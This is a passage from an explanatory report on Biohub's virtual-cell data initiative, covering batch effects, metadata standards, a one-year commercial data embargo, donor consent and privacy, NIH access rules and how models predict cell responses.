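| Protein imaging | Location of chosen proteins | Whole cells | Depends on the label | Blurs details below about 200 nanometres | Existing; large maps of perturbed cells are a goal |
| Imaging-based spatial transcriptomics | RNA from chosen genes | Tissue slices | No | Number of genes and imaging time | Existing; large three-dimensional atlases are a goal |
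| Sequencing-based spatial transcriptomics | RNA from most genes | Tissue slices | No | Little RNA at each position | Existing; large three-dimensional atlases are a goal |
| Light-sheet microscopy | Cell movement and a few labelled molecules | Embryos and small tissues | Yes | Depth, speed and data volume | Existing; billions of cells is a goal |
| X-ray crystallography | Structures of purified proteins | Single molecules | No, researchers extract the protein | Needs crystals; loses position in the cell | Existing |

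## How will data from many laboratories be made to work together?

The initiative's partners will use many of these methods, and each laboratory will use them a little differently. Their results can't be combined into one large dataset unless they are made comparable. Biohub wants the data to be AI-ready, with consistent formats, labels and quality checks, so that developers can train a model on many datasets together.

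*CZ CELLxGENE Discover* cites an estimate that only 25 percent of public single-cell datasets describe their cells well enough for other researchers to reuse them. Shared labels would help, but they can't fix counts that differ because two laboratories measured the same thing in different ways.

### How a model can mistake a laboratory for biology

A batch effect is a difference between datasets that comes from how laboratories made them rather than from biology. The cause may be the equipment, the chemicals or the person who did the experiment.

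Suppose laboratory 1 captures 5 percent of the RNA from a gene and laboratory 2 captures 15 percent. Drug X has no effect on the gene, while drug Y doubles its activity. The table shows the average count each laboratory would get.

| Cells | True number of RNA molecules | Count in laboratory 1 | Count in laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 100 | 5 | 15 |
| Treated with drug X | 100 | 5 | 15 |
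| Treated with drug Y | 200 | 10 | 30 |

If laboratory 1 measures only untreated cells and laboratory 2 measures only treated ones, the pooled data will contain a 5 for untreated cells, a 15 for drug X and a 30 for drug Y. A model trained on these data would learn that drug X triples the gene's activity and that drug Y raises it sixfold. The error follows a simple rule:

ratio of counts = ratio of capture rates × true effect

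For drug Y, this is 6 = 3 × 2. But someone who sees only the 6 can't tell whether the drug doubled the gene's activity, raised it sixfold or did nothing.

Shared controls reveal the error. If laboratory 2 also measures untreated cells, it will count 15 molecules in them. Dividing its other counts by 15 gives the true effects, 1 for drug X and 2 for drug Y.

If laboratory 2 captured every gene's RNA three times as well as laboratory 1, researchers could correct for the difference without controls by dividing each count by the cell's total. But differences in chemistry usually affect some genes more than others, so dividing by the total removes only part of the batch effect.

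A Perturb-seq screen has control cells in the same dish, so comparisons within one screen are fairly reliable. Batch effects become a bigger problem when a developer combines screens, or compares a liver cell from one laboratory with a neuron from another.

Distant laboratories can measure the same reference sample alongside their own cells. Researchers have made such samples, called Quartet, from the immune cells of a Chinese family of four. *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies using a reference-material-based ratio method* reports that dividing each sample's measurements by those of the reference corrected batch effects well.

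A reference sample can calibrate only the genes that its cells use. For any other gene, the reference count is zero, so it can't be used as a divisor. *Multi-omics data integration using ratio-based quantitative profiling with Quartet reference materials* suggests adding a small number to make the division possible, but that doesn't show how well a laboratory measures the gene. A programme that covers many cell types would therefore need several reference samples.

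Biohub's plans include a looser kind of shared control. Aevermann and colleagues want experiments to share "anchor variables", for example by measuring the same type of tissue in most of them. This is cheaper than sending every laboratory the same sample but less reliable, because livers from two donors differ biologically.

### When correction removes a real difference

Many existing datasets have no controls in common, so researchers try to remove batch effects with software. More than 200 tools exist for this, according to Open Problems' *Batch Integration*. Many of them adjust the data until cells from different batches look alike.

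In the example above, such a tool might rescale laboratory 2's treated cells so that their average matched that of laboratory 1's untreated cells. This would correctly turn drug X's 15 into 5, but it would also turn drug Y's 30 into 5, erasing a real doubling. No one could tell from the pooled data which correction was right, because every treated cell came from one laboratory and every untreated cell from the other.

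*Disentangling batch effects and biological signals across conditions in single-cell transcriptome* (Sakaguchi, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026) compares four existing tools with the team's own, Kanade, on simulated data from healthy and diseased animals, with three batches of each. The existing tools mixed the batches almost completely but failed to keep the healthy and diseased cells clearly apart. Kanade kept them apart. It trains separate parts of a neural network to predict the batch, the condition and the cell type, then sets the batch part to zero.

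Comparing three batches from the same condition helped Kanade learn what a batch effect looked like. But the part of the network reserved for batches still held enough information to predict the condition almost perfectly. The team concluded that batch effects could not be completely separated from the effects of the condition in that setting. With only one batch per condition, as in the example, no software could separate the two without outside information.

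*Spatial and single‐nuclei transcriptomics reveals idiosyncratic and generic patterns*, a study of thyroid cancer, shows how correcting for batch effects can also remove real differences between samples. The researchers processed each tumour in a separate experiment and sorted the cell nuclei into 32 groups by their RNA. In nine of the groups, more than 90 percent of the nuclei came from a single sample. A standard batch-correction tool removed most of these sample-specific groups. The researchers then processed a mixture of nuclei from two tumours in one experiment. The nuclei still grouped by tumour and not by experiment, so the differences between those two tumours were real.

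Batch correction software can also add errors. *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses* (Antonsson and Melsted, 2025) compared eight popular tools and found that seven introduced detectable distortions or altered the data considerably.

It is therefore much better to prevent the problem when planning an experiment. Each laboratory should measure several conditions, and more than one laboratory should measure each condition. Biohub can require this of the new experiments it pays for, but it can't change how laboratories designed the old ones.

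### What Biohub has announced

In October Biohub said it was bringing partners together to build "shared standards, common identifiers, and a single point of access". Shared standards would specify what each laboratory has to record and in what format. Common identifiers would give each gene, drug or cell type the same code everywhere. The gene CD274, for example, is also known as PD-L1, and a computer could treat the two names as different genes.

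In their 2025 roadmap, Aevermann and colleagues proposed leaving datasets at the institutions that made them and letting researchers search them all with one tool. For example, a scientist could search for healthy liver data from any mammal, limited to studies that measured both RNA and protein, and download the results together. The team invited a first group of users to test an early version.

The main reason for this design is cost. Aevermann and colleagues estimate that moving a petabyte out of a commercial cloud costs $50,000 or more. At that price, each download of the 3.1 petabytes that Illumina has generated for its cell atlas would cost about $155,000. But every institution has to keep its own servers fast and reliable, or part of the collection will become unavailable.

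The roadmap also set out a plan to release data before standardising them, then convert them to common formats over the following quarters. Researchers would get the data sooner, but the first versions would take more work to use.

The US government may end up with more than one such access point. In 2025, a national commission on biotechnology recommended a "Web of Biological Data" for federally funded datasets. EBRC (2026), an engineering biology consortium, warned in an April policy memo that without coordinated governance, the Genesis Mission and similar programmes could reproduce the fragmentation they were meant to fix.

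### The CELLxGENE schema

CELLxGENE is the best guide to how Biohub's standards might work in practice. Its schema is a set of rules for describing single-cell data, and software checks every submission against it. Contributors must supply a table of raw counts, with one row for each cell and one column for each gene, and describe each cell in 11 required fields. The table below describes an invented lung cell, using the fields in *CELLxGENE Schema*, the Swiss data-analysis platform ASAP's guide to version 7.1.0.

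| Required field | Example |
|---|---|
| Method of measurement | A code for the type of RNA sequencing |
| Cell type | CL:0002063 (pulmonary alveolar type 2 cell) |
| Tissue | A code for lung |
| Kind of material | Tissue (and not, for example, an organoid or cell line) |
| Disease | PATO:0000461 (healthy) |
| Stage of development | A code for the donor's age |
| Sex | A code for female |
| Self-reported ethnicity | A code, or "unknown" |
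| Donor | Donor 17 |
| Preparation | Whole cell (and not only its nucleus) |
| Primary record | True |

The last field marks one record of each cell as the original, so researchers can avoid counting a cell twice when it appears in more than one dataset.

Most of the codes come from ontologies, which are controlled vocabularies that also record how terms relate to each other. The code for the lung cell comes from the Cell Ontology, first released in 2004. *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues, 2026) explains that the cell's definition covers its place in the lung, its shape and its production of surfactant, a fluid that coats the air sacs. The ontology lists "type II pneumocyte" as a synonym, so a search for either name finds the same cells. A separate ontology, Uberon, does the same for tissues and organs.

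Because the terms are linked, a search for "T cell" can also return cells with more specific labels. CELLxGENE's combined view of human T cells includes more than 60 of these labels. A contributor who is unsure of a cell's exact type can choose a broader term instead of guessing.

Using consistent names from an ontology doesn't ensure that cells are labelled correctly. CELLxGENE's contributors assign cell types from their own analyses, and two laboratories may label similar cells differently. Because the Cell Ontology describes normal cell types, it may also lack an accurate term for a tumour cell or for a healthy cell that a drug has pushed into an unusual state. A virtual cell is supposed to predict many such states.

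The schema leaves out much that could help explain batch effects. Its designers kept the number of required fields low to avoid discouraging contributors. The Human Cell Atlas asks for more, including whether a sample came from surgery or a dead donor and whether it was collected by biopsy, brush or surgical removal, according to its data portal. The atlas's *Data Ingestion Instructions* (2025) explains that the organisers use such details to decide how far to correct the data without hiding real differences.

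### Adding perturbations and images

CELLxGENE's developers review the schema every six months and update old datasets to match. In early 2025 they added vocabularies for more species, according to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *cellxgene-ontology-guide*. Biohub will need these vocabularies because it plans to profile 100 million cells from 25 animal species.

The schema can now describe genetic perturbations, which is a more important change for the initiative. ASAP's guide to version 7.1.0 lists fields for the type of perturbation, the sequence that a CRISPR guide matches and that guide's role in the experiment. The schema was still at version 6.0.0 when Aevermann and colleagues cited it in October 2025.

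Drug experiments still have less support. The guide lists an optional field for the experimental condition, but none for a drug's dose or the time since treatment. A cell an hour after a low dose may look very different from one a day after a high dose, so a model needs both dose and time. *Chem-PerturBridge* (2026), which combines drug datasets from different sources, has standard fields for compound, dose, time, plate and well. The plate and well fields help researchers find batch effects within a single experiment.

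Images need different rules because a microscope doesn't produce a table of cells and genes. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative has separate schemas for images and for mass spectrometry, a method of identifying proteins and other molecules by their mass. Its *Cross Modality Schema* covers all types of data and requires contributors to record the method, organism, tissue, kind of material, disease and stage of development.

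With those fields, a researcher can find both images and RNA counts from healthy human liver. But the common schema has no field for perturbations, so the researcher can't use it to find images and RNA counts from cells that lost the same gene. Developers would need to match the data by lost gene to train one model on both Perturb-seq and optical pooled screens. Contributors may add extra fields, but the matching will work only if they all add the same ones.

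Even the existing fields don't match perfectly. The common schema uses "cell culture" for a kind of material that ASAP's guide to the CELLxGENE schema lists as "primary cell culture". Software can easily translate between the two once someone has noticed the difference.

### Old NIH data and new data

NIH's data, which cost more than $500 million to produce, are harder to standardise because they come from so many programmes. An NIH official said in September that the agency's data were scattered across 27 institutes and centres and were "really hard to find", according to MeriTalk.

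NIH's National Library of Medicine already has tools for describing data consistently. They include Medical Subject Headings, a controlled vocabulary for medicine, and Common Data Elements, which standardise how researchers collect and record information. The library is now planning for computers as well as people to use its resources, according to FedTech's *From Research Standards to the Electronic Medical Record* (2026).

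Biohub is particularly likely to use the Sequence Read Archive, a public collection of raw sequencing data run by the National Library of Medicine's National Center for Biotechnology Information. Before NIH joined the initiative, Aevermann and colleagues were already planning to use it.

The NIH Common Fund, which supports projects across the agency's institutes, brings more organised collections. Its data ecosystem has five centres that combine results from many of its programmes, according to ORAU's *About NIH Common Fund programs*. Another Common Fund programme, Bridge2AI, produces datasets specifically for AI research. One of these, the *CRISPR Perturbation Cell Atlas* (2025), includes raw data from a genome-scale perturbation screen, so it would suit the initiative much better than another atlas of undisturbed cells.

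Most older data are less suitable because researchers collected them to answer other questions. A team comparing healthy and diseased lungs had no reason to include a reference sample for model developers fifteen years later. If the team didn't record how long a sample waited before freezing, Biohub probably can't find out now. Standardisation can put the surviving information into a common form, but it can't recover missing details. If only one laboratory studied a disease, standardisation also can't separate the disease's effects on the data from the laboratory's.

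New data can avoid many of these problems. Tahoe, Arc and Biohub chose the drugs and disease models for their joint dataset together, and Tahoe will measure all of them with the same technology, according to Arc Institute. The results will therefore contain fewer of the differences between laboratories that can distort a model's predictions. For predicting responses to drugs, 100 million cells from such a project may well be more useful than several hundred million from unrelated studies.

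But if every laboratory uses the same protocol, and it always misses certain RNAs or damages fragile cells, every dataset will have the same gap. A model may also learn the quirks of that protocol and then make poor predictions for other laboratories. Old data come from many methods, donors and diseases, including rare ones that would be slow and expensive to collect again. CELLxGENE's human data alone cover 132 diseases, although most come from adults of European or unknown ethnicity.

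Reusing old data is also becoming easier. The Arc Institute used AI agents to find public sequencing data, extract the descriptions and process all the raw reads the same way. *scBaseCamp* reports that this produced a collection of more than 230 million cells. Uniform processing removes differences caused by counting RNA with different software or versions of the genome, but not differences that arose in the laboratory, such as the capture rates in the example above.

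Old data can be useful for testing models as well as training them. If a model makes good predictions for a laboratory whose data it has never seen, it has probably learned more than the quirks of one protocol. Before running such a test, researchers need to know how well the laboratories' results agree. *Chem-PerturBridge* lets them compare the effects of the same drug in different datasets. They can judge that agreement against how similar the effects of different drugs are in the same type of cell, and how similar repeats are within one dataset. If a drug's effects in two laboratories are no more alike than the effects of two unrelated drugs, a model can't be expected to match both laboratories, and pooling their data may do more harm than good.

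## Who gets the data, when, and with what restrictions?

In April 2026 Biohub promised to make the data it generates open and freely available. In October its head of science, Alex Rives, added that companies that pay for data will get it a year before the public does. Data from government-funded work will not be delayed in this way. Privacy rules will restrict some human data, regardless of who paid for it.

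### April's promise and October's terms

At the launch, Biohub applied its promise of open data to "the data it generates", including data from its own laboratories. It didn't explicitly extend the promise to data that other scientists would produce with its $100 million in grants, though it wanted the wider effort to create open resources too. Priscilla Chan (2026), in *If AI Can Model Cells, Science Can Deliver Cures*, called more broadly for "a massive, public resource" covering every type of cell and every state a cell can be in. A newsletter from the week of the launch, *This week in AIxBio (April 30, 2026)*, described the plan as having "all Biohub-generated data released openly".

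None of these statements included a release date, and the data will still become public, so the embargo doesn't contradict them. But a scientist who read them in April had no reason to expect a year's wait.

Commercial funders will have exclusive access to the data for one year, according to Constantin's account of what Rives told Axios on October 7. Rives told Reuters the same day that the funders could work on the data for a time before it became "a public scientific resource", and that the parallel government-funded work would carry no such restriction. In the Reuters story, which KSL published, Chan called the project "a community asset, not just for one group".

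Accounts differ on which data the embargo covers. Constantin wrote that the companies would get "the data" first, which could mean everything the initiative produces. 科技日报, also citing Axios, said the exclusive year applied only to data that the companies help to develop, and that release dates and conditions may therefore vary between datasets. The narrower version fits better with Rives's exemption for government work. If the embargo covers only what the companies' $300 million pays for, it will not apply to work funded by the rest of the $1.3 billion that the partners have committed since April, which is more than three quarters of the total.

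| Who pays | Access for the public | Embargo | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biohub | Open and freely available | None announced | Release dates, licence, terms for outside grant holders |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | Public after the embargo | One year | When the year starts, licence, whether the companies must share models |
| Department of Energy | Public, with no commercial embargo | None, according to Rives | Release dates, licence, where the data will be |
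| NIH (existing data) | Depends on the rules for each dataset | None, according to Rives | Which datasets NIH will include, and whether any need special permission |

The categories in the table will be hard to separate in practice. Suppose Meta pays for the cells and chemicals in a screen, Biohub's staff photograph the cells with a microscope Biohub bought, and a Department of Energy supercomputer processes the images. The embargo, Biohub's April promise and the exemption for government work would all seem to apply.

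Biohub could solve this by embargoing only the datasets that companies mostly paid for. It could instead embargo every dataset to which a company contributed, but then a company that paid a tenth of the cost could delay the release of the whole dataset. Because Biohub and Meta share a founder, Biohub would be wise to publish a rule before a dispute over a particular dataset arises.

### When the first data could become public

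Rives expected a first dataset in about a year, or around October 2027. He didn't say who would pay for it or how soon after completion Biohub would release it. The table shows the earliest public dates under several assumptions.

| Dataset | Assumption | Earliest public date |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset, with Biohub or government money | Biohub releases it as soon as it is ready | October 2027 |
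| First dataset, with company money | The year starts when the companies receive early batches, in April 2027 | April 2028 |
| First dataset, with company money | The year starts when the dataset is complete | October 2028 |
| Last dataset, with company money | Laboratories finish it in October 2031, five years after the companies joined | October 2032 |

If the year started when the companies signed up, in October 2026, the embargo on the first dataset would end at about the time the dataset was ready, so the companies would gain nothing from the embargo.

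The Billion Cells Project provides some support for Rives's schedule. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative announced the project in February 2025, and its first data, on T cells, came out in draft about ten months later. But the T cell team used established methods and may have started before the announcement. A dataset that depends on one of Biohub's new microscopes would probably take longer.

The last row of the table matters for judging the programme. Rives expects accurate models within five years. If a company announces such a model in October 2031, outsiders will not yet have the company-funded data that laboratories finished after October 2030, and the model's accuracy may depend on that data.

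The size of that gap depends on how fast the collection grows. Let D(t) be the total amount of company-funded data that laboratories have finished by year t. With a one-year embargo, the public has D(t − 1). If the total grows by a factor g each year, then

public share = D(t − 1) / D(t) = 1/g

If the collection grows tenfold in five years, it grows by a factor of about 1.58 a year, and the public would have about 63 percent of it at any time. With hundredfold growth, the yearly factor is about 2.5 and the public would have about 40 percent. The more the initiative speeds up measurement, the smaller the public's share will be, even though the embargo stays the same length.

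### Is a year's head start a fair price?

Rives argued that the initiative has to offer companies something in return for their money. If they would have paid nothing without the embargo, the public gains from it, because scientists will get the data a year late instead of never. Government-funded data will have no embargo, and Biohub has announced none for the data it generates itself.

A company that pays for cell data can keep the results private. Illumina is already building its Billion Cell Atlas with three drug companies as a commercial product. One year of exclusivity followed by public release is generous by comparison. The companies may also find it easier to agree to a fixed delay than to negotiate over each dataset.

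Jin Xin, a deputy director of the Chinese genomics company BGI's research institute in Shenzhen, expects open, standardised data to let more laboratories and companies take part in AI drug development, according to 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily). He thinks competition might then shift from owning data to abilities such as building general models, testing their predictions in the laboratory and turning them into treatments. This would benefit newcomers even if they had to wait a year for the data.

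The argument for the embargo is weaker if the companies would have paid without it. They have their own reasons to want these data, and none of them can easily produce enough alone. Some companies release data without such an embargo agreement. Biohub's *GEN, STAT cite CZI datasets and models as advancements* praises the drug developer Xaira Therapeutics for making a Perturb-seq dataset public, and calls the open sharing of datasets and models "paramount for the field to advance".

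Philanthropy is another way to address the funding problem Rives described. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) explain in *Public Data for Health* that the OpenAI Foundation's grants are for datasets that might never exist otherwise, because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them. The foundation plans to make the data broadly available to researchers, but its first round of grants covers many subjects besides cells.

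A year is also a long time in this field. Google DeepMind already has a model of cell responses, CellGemma, that it could train on new data as soon as they arrive. If training takes six months, the company will have an improved model six months after receiving a dataset, while an equally fast outsider who has to wait out the embargo will have one after eighteen. The outsider will eventually catch up on that dataset, but the company will stay a year ahead as long as new embargoed data keep arriving.

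Patents could extend the advantage far beyond a year. A company that finds a new use for a compound during the embargo can apply for a patent before its competitors have seen the evidence, and a patent normally lasts 20 years from the application date. The company would still have to show that the use was new and not obvious. Most promising compounds also fail later, so the longer advantage would matter only for the few that succeed.

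Exclusive data also make it harder to judge a model. Isomorphic Labs said that its drug-design system, IsoDDE, owed its performance to a combination of computing power, data and algorithms, according to Scientific American. Diego del Alamo, a computational structural biologist, pointed out that the company had tried to get other companies' private data on protein structures, so outsiders couldn't tell how much any extra data had helped. Similarly, if a commercial funder's virtual-cell model beats everyone else's during the embargo, other scientists won't know whether the company had a better method or more data.

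Biohub could reduce this problem by withholding part of each dataset from everyone, including the funders, and using it to test all the models together. The OpenAI Foundation is funding OpenADMET to do something similar for drug chemistry. OpenADMET will run competitions in which researchers predict how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules before they see the measurements.

The companies may also have an advantage that outlasts the embargo. 科技日报 describes AI companies as moving into designing experiments as well as paying for them. A company that helps choose which cells and drugs Biohub tests will get data suited to its own questions. The public will eventually get the same data, but might have chosen different experiments.

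The embargo looks defensible for data that the companies pay for and nobody else would have funded. It would be much harder to justify if it also covered the data Biohub generates itself, which Biohub promised in April to make freely available.

### How other large projects released their data

Biohub often compares its plans with the Human Genome Project, which had much stricter rules on releasing data and gave nobody early access in return for money. In February 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories should release assembled stretches of DNA sequence longer than about 1,000 letters, preferably within 24 hours. They wanted to prevent laboratories from hoarding the sequence, patenting it or duplicating each other's work.

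The 24-hour rule would be hard to apply to a perturbation screen, because half a screen may lack the control cells needed to interpret it, whereas a stretch of DNA sequence is useful on its own. The genome project also relied on governments and charities, so its leaders didn't have to attract corporate funders. Celera, a company that set out to sequence the genome with private money, sold subscriptions to its database.

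The SNP Consortium is a better test of Rives's argument. Ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, started it in 1999 to map common single-letter differences in human DNA. The companies paid for much of the work but got no early access to the results. They wanted a shared map that no competitor could patent. In April, Biohub mentioned the consortium as a past project that Broad Institute scientists took part in.

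So companies will sometimes pay for open data without an embargo. But the map was a tool that they all needed and could hardly sell. Data on how cells respond could point directly to a new drug, so companies have more reason to want the data before others get it.

UK Biobank, which holds health data and samples from 500,000 British volunteers, made a deal much closer to Biohub's. In 2019 Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay half the £200 million cost of sequencing all the volunteers' genomes. In return they got the data nine months before other researchers. Those researchers still have to apply and pay a fee, so the data are less open than Biohub's are supposed to be.

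Academic scientists also often keep new data to themselves for a while. Under the data-sharing policy that NIH introduced in January 2023, the scientists it funds have to share their data by the time they publish or their grant ends, whichever comes first. A team with a five-year grant and no publications could keep its data to itself for most of that time.

| Project | Who gets the data first | For how long |
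|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Nobody | Release within 24 hours |
| SNP Consortium | Nobody | Funders and the public get the data together |
| UK Biobank genome sequencing | Companies that paid | Nine months |
| Research under NIH's 2023 policy | The scientists who collected the data | Until publication or the end of the grant |
| Virtual Biology Initiative, company-funded data | Companies that paid | One year |

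Biohub's embargo is three months longer than UK Biobank's but may well be shorter than the time many academic teams take to release their data. However, an academic team usually keeps only one project's data to itself, whereas the initiative's commercial funders would get early access to some of the largest datasets in the field.

### Licences, and models trained during the embargo

Biohub doesn't appear to have announced the licence that will determine what people may do with the initiative's data once they are public. "Freely available" could mean that anyone may use the data for any purpose, or only that downloading them costs nothing.

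Biohub's existing practice suggests the first. CELLxGENE distributes its datasets under a Creative Commons licence that allows any use, including commercial, as long as users credit the source. The Protein Data Bank goes further and puts its structures in the public domain, so users don't have to credit anyone, although scientists normally do.

If Biohub released the data under a licence that banned commercial use, academic scientists could use it after the one-year embargo, but a small biotechnology company could not. Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta would presumably keep the commercial rights they had paid for, so their one-year advantage over other companies would become permanent. Nothing Rives or Biohub has said suggests they plan this, but only a published licence can rule it out.

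Licences for data can also be hard to enforce. US copyright law doesn't protect facts, and a count of RNA molecules is a fact. Biohub could get more control by asking users to accept a contract before downloading, but then it would have to decide who could sign and what to do if someone broke the terms. Contracts would also be awkward for developers who combine thousands of datasets automatically.

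It is also unclear whether companies will have to share the models they train during the embargo. Neither Rives's description of the embargo nor Biohub's announcements mention such a requirement. Without one, companies could keep those models private even after the one-year embargo ends and the data becomes public.

Isomorphic's handling of IsoDDE suggests how it might act. It published a report on IsoDDE's performance but had no plans to reveal the "secret sauce" behind it, according to Scientific American. The company's president, Max Jaderberg, hoped the report would "galvanize" other teams, which would have to work out the method for themselves.

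Biohub could ask companies to release their models in exchange for early access, but this might put off the drug developers it wants to approach next. It could instead ask companies only to let outside scientists test the models, without seeing how they work. Biohub says it wants the global scientific community to build and use models "collectively", which would be difficult if the best ones were private.

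### Consent and the risk of identifying donors

Access depends on consent as well as money. A laboratory may share data from a person's cells only in ways that fit what that person agreed to.

Some donors allow any research, while others allow only research on a particular disease or only research by nonprofit organisations. These limits add up when a developer combines datasets. If one dataset is open to all research, a second only to cancer research and a third only to nonprofit research, then a model trained on all three should be used only for nonprofit cancer research. Biohub can convert the datasets to the same format, but that doesn't expand what the donors agreed to.

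Even cells that laboratories have grown for decades can raise this problem. HeLa cells, the most widely used human cell line, came from a tumour in Henrietta Lacks, a Black American woman who died in 1951. Her doctors had not asked her permission to use the cells for research. In 2013 German scientists published the HeLa genome, which revealed genetic information about her living relatives, and withdrew it after the family objected. NIH then agreed with the family that scientists would have to apply to see the full sequence and that family members would help review the applications.

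Removing a donor's name doesn't make genetic data anonymous. Consider a place in the genome where two versions of a DNA letter are equally common. Everyone inherits two copies, so a quarter of people have two of the first version, half have one of each, and a quarter have two of the second. The chance that two unrelated people match at that place is

(1/4)² + (1/2)² + (1/4)² = 3/8

The chance of matching at all 30 independent places is (3/8)³⁰, or about 1.7 in 10 trillion. Among 8 billion people, the expected number of chance matches is about 0.001, so 30 such letters are enough to single out almost anyone who doesn't have an identical twin.

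The raw output of single-cell RNA sequencing can reveal far more than 30 such letters, because it records the sequences of RNA copied from the donor's genes. Someone with a person's DNA sequence, perhaps from a genealogy website, could check it against the data for a match. A match would show that the person had given cells to the study and reveal any disease recorded with the sample.

Tables of RNA counts are safer because they leave out the sequences. They still contain some genetic information, since certain DNA differences make nearby genes more or less active. The more genes and cells a dataset covers, the better an analyst can guess a donor's DNA from the counts. The size and detail that make a dataset useful for training a virtual cell therefore also increase this risk.

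Many laboratories therefore publish the counts openly and restrict the raw sequences. CELLxGENE collects counts, which are enough to train most of today's models. But a developer who wants to learn how differences in DNA change a cell's response also needs the donors' genetic data. Restrictions on that data will matter for the 10,000 human donors Aevermann and colleagues proposed to profile.

Open release is also irreversible. If a donor withdraws consent, a repository can delete its own copy but not the copies others have downloaded. The OpenAI Foundation faces the same difficulty with a grant to the University of North Carolina, which will collect data from hundreds of tumours and publish the data without the patients' identities. Mahajan and Trefethen say broad access must go together with patient privacy.

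### NIH's controlled-access data

NIH keeps much of its sensitive human data under controlled access. A scientist who wants the data submits an application describing a research project, and a senior official at the scientist's institution signs it. An NIH committee checks that the project fits the donors' consent. The institution must keep the data on secure computers and may not pass them on.

This system doesn't fit easily with open release through a single point of access. Biohub could make all the datasets searchable in one place and have scientists apply to NIH for the restricted ones, but those data still wouldn't be open. NIH promised to help standardise only "appropriate" datasets, and it may leave some out for reasons of consent or privacy.

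NIH added further limits in 2025 with two sets of rules. The first, in effect since April 4, bars institutions in what the US government calls countries of concern from NIH's controlled-access repositories. The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The rule depends on where the institution is, so it does not bar a Chinese citizen at a university in Boston.

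Biohub has promised to serve scientists worldwide, and some of them work in the countries on NIH's list. Jin told 科技日报 that he hoped China would play a larger part in the world's open biological data. His colleagues in Shenzhen could download the initiative's open data, but they couldn't apply for NIH's restricted data. If Biohub combined the two in one dataset, it would have to deny them access to the whole dataset or remove the restricted data first.

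NIH's other change in 2025 concerned generative AI models, which produce new data resembling their training data. These models can sometimes memorise and reproduce part of that training data, so sharing a model could reveal a donor's genetic information. NIH told scientists not to share generative models trained on controlled-access human genomic data with people outside their approved projects, and not to keep the models after those projects end. Its definition of genomic data includes RNA sequencing.

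This could force developers to choose between a more complete model and a more open one. A virtual cell trained only on open counts could be released to everyone. If its developers added restricted data to teach it how genetic differences affect cells, NIH's guidance would prevent them from publishing it. They could train two versions, or test whether the model had memorised any of that data and ask NIH for permission to release it.

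NIH can change both sets of rules, and Biohub will have to follow those in force when it releases each dataset or model. Most of NIH's existing data come from people who consented before anyone had thought of a virtual cell. The initiative's new experiments can avoid many of these problems if laboratories ask donors for permission to share their data openly and use them for AI training, including by companies.

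### Could open cell data help someone do harm?

The week Biohub launched the initiative, concern about AI and biological weapons was mostly about chatbots. *This week in AIxBio (April 30, 2026)* described a *New York Times* investigation in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude produced detailed plans for assembling and spreading pathogens. The same issue covered Biohub's announcement but did not suggest that cell data posed a similar danger.

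In 2026, some biosecurity researchers proposed restricting a narrow class of pathogen data used for training AI, such as measurements showing which genetic changes make a virus spread more easily or escape immunity. A model trained on those data might help someone design a more dangerous virus. The researchers would leave most biological data open.

Most of the initiative's planned data would fall outside that class because it records how human or animal cells respond to a genetic change or a drug. Experiments that infect cells with a virus could be an exception, especially if they compared many versions of the virus. Biohub has not announced any such experiments, but infection is a natural subject for anyone trying to model the immune system.

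Drug screens carry a different risk, since a model that predicts which compounds harm cells could help someone look for poisons. In 2022 scientists at the US company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported changing a drug-design model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In less than six hours it suggested 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. But making a poison takes skill and materials, and chemists already have plenty of public data on toxic compounds, so the initiative's data would probably add little to this danger. The data would also help drug developers discard harmful compounds sooner.

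Biohub doesn't appear to have published a policy on misuse for the initiative. The closest its April announcement comes is a remark about projects that "safely make data available", made by Nicole Mather, who chairs an advisory group at the campus where the Sanger Institute is based. A short list of experiments whose data need a security review before release would cover the few difficult cases without delaying the rest.

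## Which predictive models are the data meant to train?

Nicole Kleinstreuer of NIH described the initiative's goal as "universal cell models" that can "predict how any cell responds to an intervention", according to Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026).

Biohub expects scientists around the world to build models from the initiative's data and has not announced a single design for them. Scientists can train models of many designs on the same screen of treated cells. Biohub and the Arc Institute have already released models trained on older data, and these are the best guide to what the new designs might look like.

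### The prediction task

Each prediction starts with a population of cells in some context, such as T cells from one donor or a line of liver cancer cells. *AUC-PR is a More Informative Metric for Assessing the Biological Relevance* writes the context as c and the perturbation as a, with a = 0 for cells that researchers left alone. If F(c, a) is the distribution of gene activity among the cells in one experiment, the task is

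F(c, 0), c, a → F(c, a)

The model receives a sample of untreated cells, the context and the perturbation, and must predict what the population will look like afterwards. *Virtual cells* points out that a full description of the perturbation also includes the dose and the time since treatment.

The experiments form a large grid, with a row for each context and a column for each perturbation. Tahoe-100M, for example, has 50 rows and about 1,100 columns. Laboratories fill in some squares and the model has to predict others. Some gaps are much harder to fill than others:

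- If researchers have tested a drug on other cells, and other drugs on these cells, the model can draw on both.
- If nobody has tested any drug on these cells, the model has only their untreated state to show how they differ from cells it knows.
- If nobody has tested the drug on any cell, the model needs other information about the drug, such as its chemical structure.

A truly universal model would have to handle all of these gaps, including a new drug in a new kind of cell.

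### Why the answer is a distribution

Suppose that untreated cells have 10 RNA molecules from some gene, and treated cells have an average of 20. Every cell may have doubled its count. Or nine cells in ten may still have 10 molecules while the tenth has 110, which gives the same average:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 110 = 20

If the gene helps cells survive the drug, that tenth cell could regrow a tumour, and a model that predicted only the average would miss it.

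The way biologists collect the data also favours predicting distributions. Adduri, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting cellular responses to perturbation across diverse contexts with State*, describe each measurement roughly as

treated cell = same cell before treatment + effect on that cell + noise

Sequencing destroys cells, so nobody can measure the same cell both with and without treatment. A model therefore has to learn by comparing whole populations of treated and untreated cells.

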